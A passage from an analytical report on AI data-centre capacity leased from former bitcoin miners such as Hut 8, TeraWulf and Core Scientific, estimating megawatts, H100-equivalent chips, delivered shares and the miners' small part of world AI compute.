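| Applied Digital | 1,410 | 1,218,000 |
| Hut 8 | 949 | 820,000 |
| TeraWulf | 839 | 725,000 |
| Core Scientific | 590 | 510,000 |
| Galaxy Digital | 526 | 454,000 |
| Cipher | 493 | 426,000 |
| Total | 4,807 | 4,153,000 |

The totals match the individual leases where these can be checked. Hut 8's 949 megawatts consist of 245 at River Bend and 704 at Beacon Point. TeraWulf's 839 megawatts consist of 378 that Fluidstack rents, 401 that Anthropic has leased in Kentucky and about 60 more at Lake Mariner.

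The six companies' sites will probably hold more than the estimated 4.2 million H100e once they are all built. Epoch AI now estimates that Abilene has 1,019,000 H100e on 824 megawatts, or 1,237 per megawatt. At that ratio, the sites would hold 5.9 million. Many of the halls won't open until 2027 or 2028, when tenants will be installing still newer chips.

The July total is also out of date. Core Scientific has since leased about 530 megawatts to AMD, and Applied Digital has leased another 150. Riot has contracts for 1,151 megawatts and CleanSpark for 175, and neither was among the six. These leases and contracts would bring the total to about 6,800 megawatts, or 5.9 million H100e at the lower ratio. That total excludes Hut 8's December lease and the chips IREN owns.

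Bernstein estimated that about 600 megawatts, or 12% of the contracted total, had been delivered by the summer. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases and Built a Quarter* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) puts the share at roughly a quarter and cites a similar figure that the asset manager VanEck published in June. Miners signed about $44 billion of new leases in the six weeks before that article, which lowered the share by adding unbuilt capacity to the total. The counts may also cover different companies.

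Bernstein's figure looks more accurate for the six companies in the table. A quarter of their contracted capacity would be 1,200 megawatts. Core Scientific was billing for 437 megawatts in mid-July, TeraWulf had about 100 at most, and Hut 8's two campuses were still under construction. Cipher recorded its first lease revenue only that quarter. Applied Digital and Galaxy would have needed to supply most of the remaining 660 megawatts, which seems a lot.

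Bernstein's analysts nevertheless praised the miners for "a pattern of on-time delivery", although Core Scientific's conversions ran late. VanEck expected the delivered share to fall further before it rises, because much of the large construction work starts only in 2027 and 2028. Some of that work may also face new political obstacles. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on new permits for hyperscale data centres above 50 megawatts.

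### Comparing the miners with the world total

In late November 2026, the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. If they held 46% of the world's capacity, the total would be about 33 gigawatts, or 33 million H100e at roughly 1,000 per megawatt. Using the interval for that share, the total could be between 19 million and 50 million H100e. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. The same growth in 2026 would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of the year, somewhat higher than the estimate of 33 million.

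If the world total is the lower figure of 33 million H100e, the 600 megawatts that Bernstein counted in July would account for about 1.6% of it. The full 4.2 million H100e would be about 13%, but that overstates the miners' share because it compares buildings due in 2027 and 2028 with chips running today. If the world total grew 2.6-fold again in 2027, the 4.2 million would be about 5% of it. Former mines are large enough to train many models above the legal thresholds, but they hold a small part of the world's AI chips and probably will for some years.

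The miners' megawatts shouldn't be added to the other totals. The chips at Denton appear in Core Scientific's contracts, in CoreWeave's fleet and, if the reported plan went ahead, in OpenAI's computing capacity. Adding OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts and Core Scientific's 590 megawatts would give 3.3 gigawatts, but it would count those chips two or three times. It would also mix capacity that was running at the end of 2025 with capacity that was only contracted.

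The research firm Structure Research addresses this problem in its *Market Share Report*, which costs $9,500 and combines detailed figures for 14 companies with a summary of 38 neoclouds and government-backed operators. In the report, the capacity that companies own must equal the capacity that companies use. For example, if CoreWeave owns 850 megawatts, the amounts that OpenAI, Meta and everyone else use must add up to 850.

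Structure Research's headline numbers are harder to compare with Epoch AI's. The firm expects AI data centres to grow from about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power to 150 by 2030. The starting figure must be from some years ago or use a narrower definition, since OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Growing from about 33 gigawatts now to 150 in four years would take growth of about 46% a year. OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2025, so Structure Research seems to expect growth to slow considerably, and the miners' last halls would open during that slowdown.
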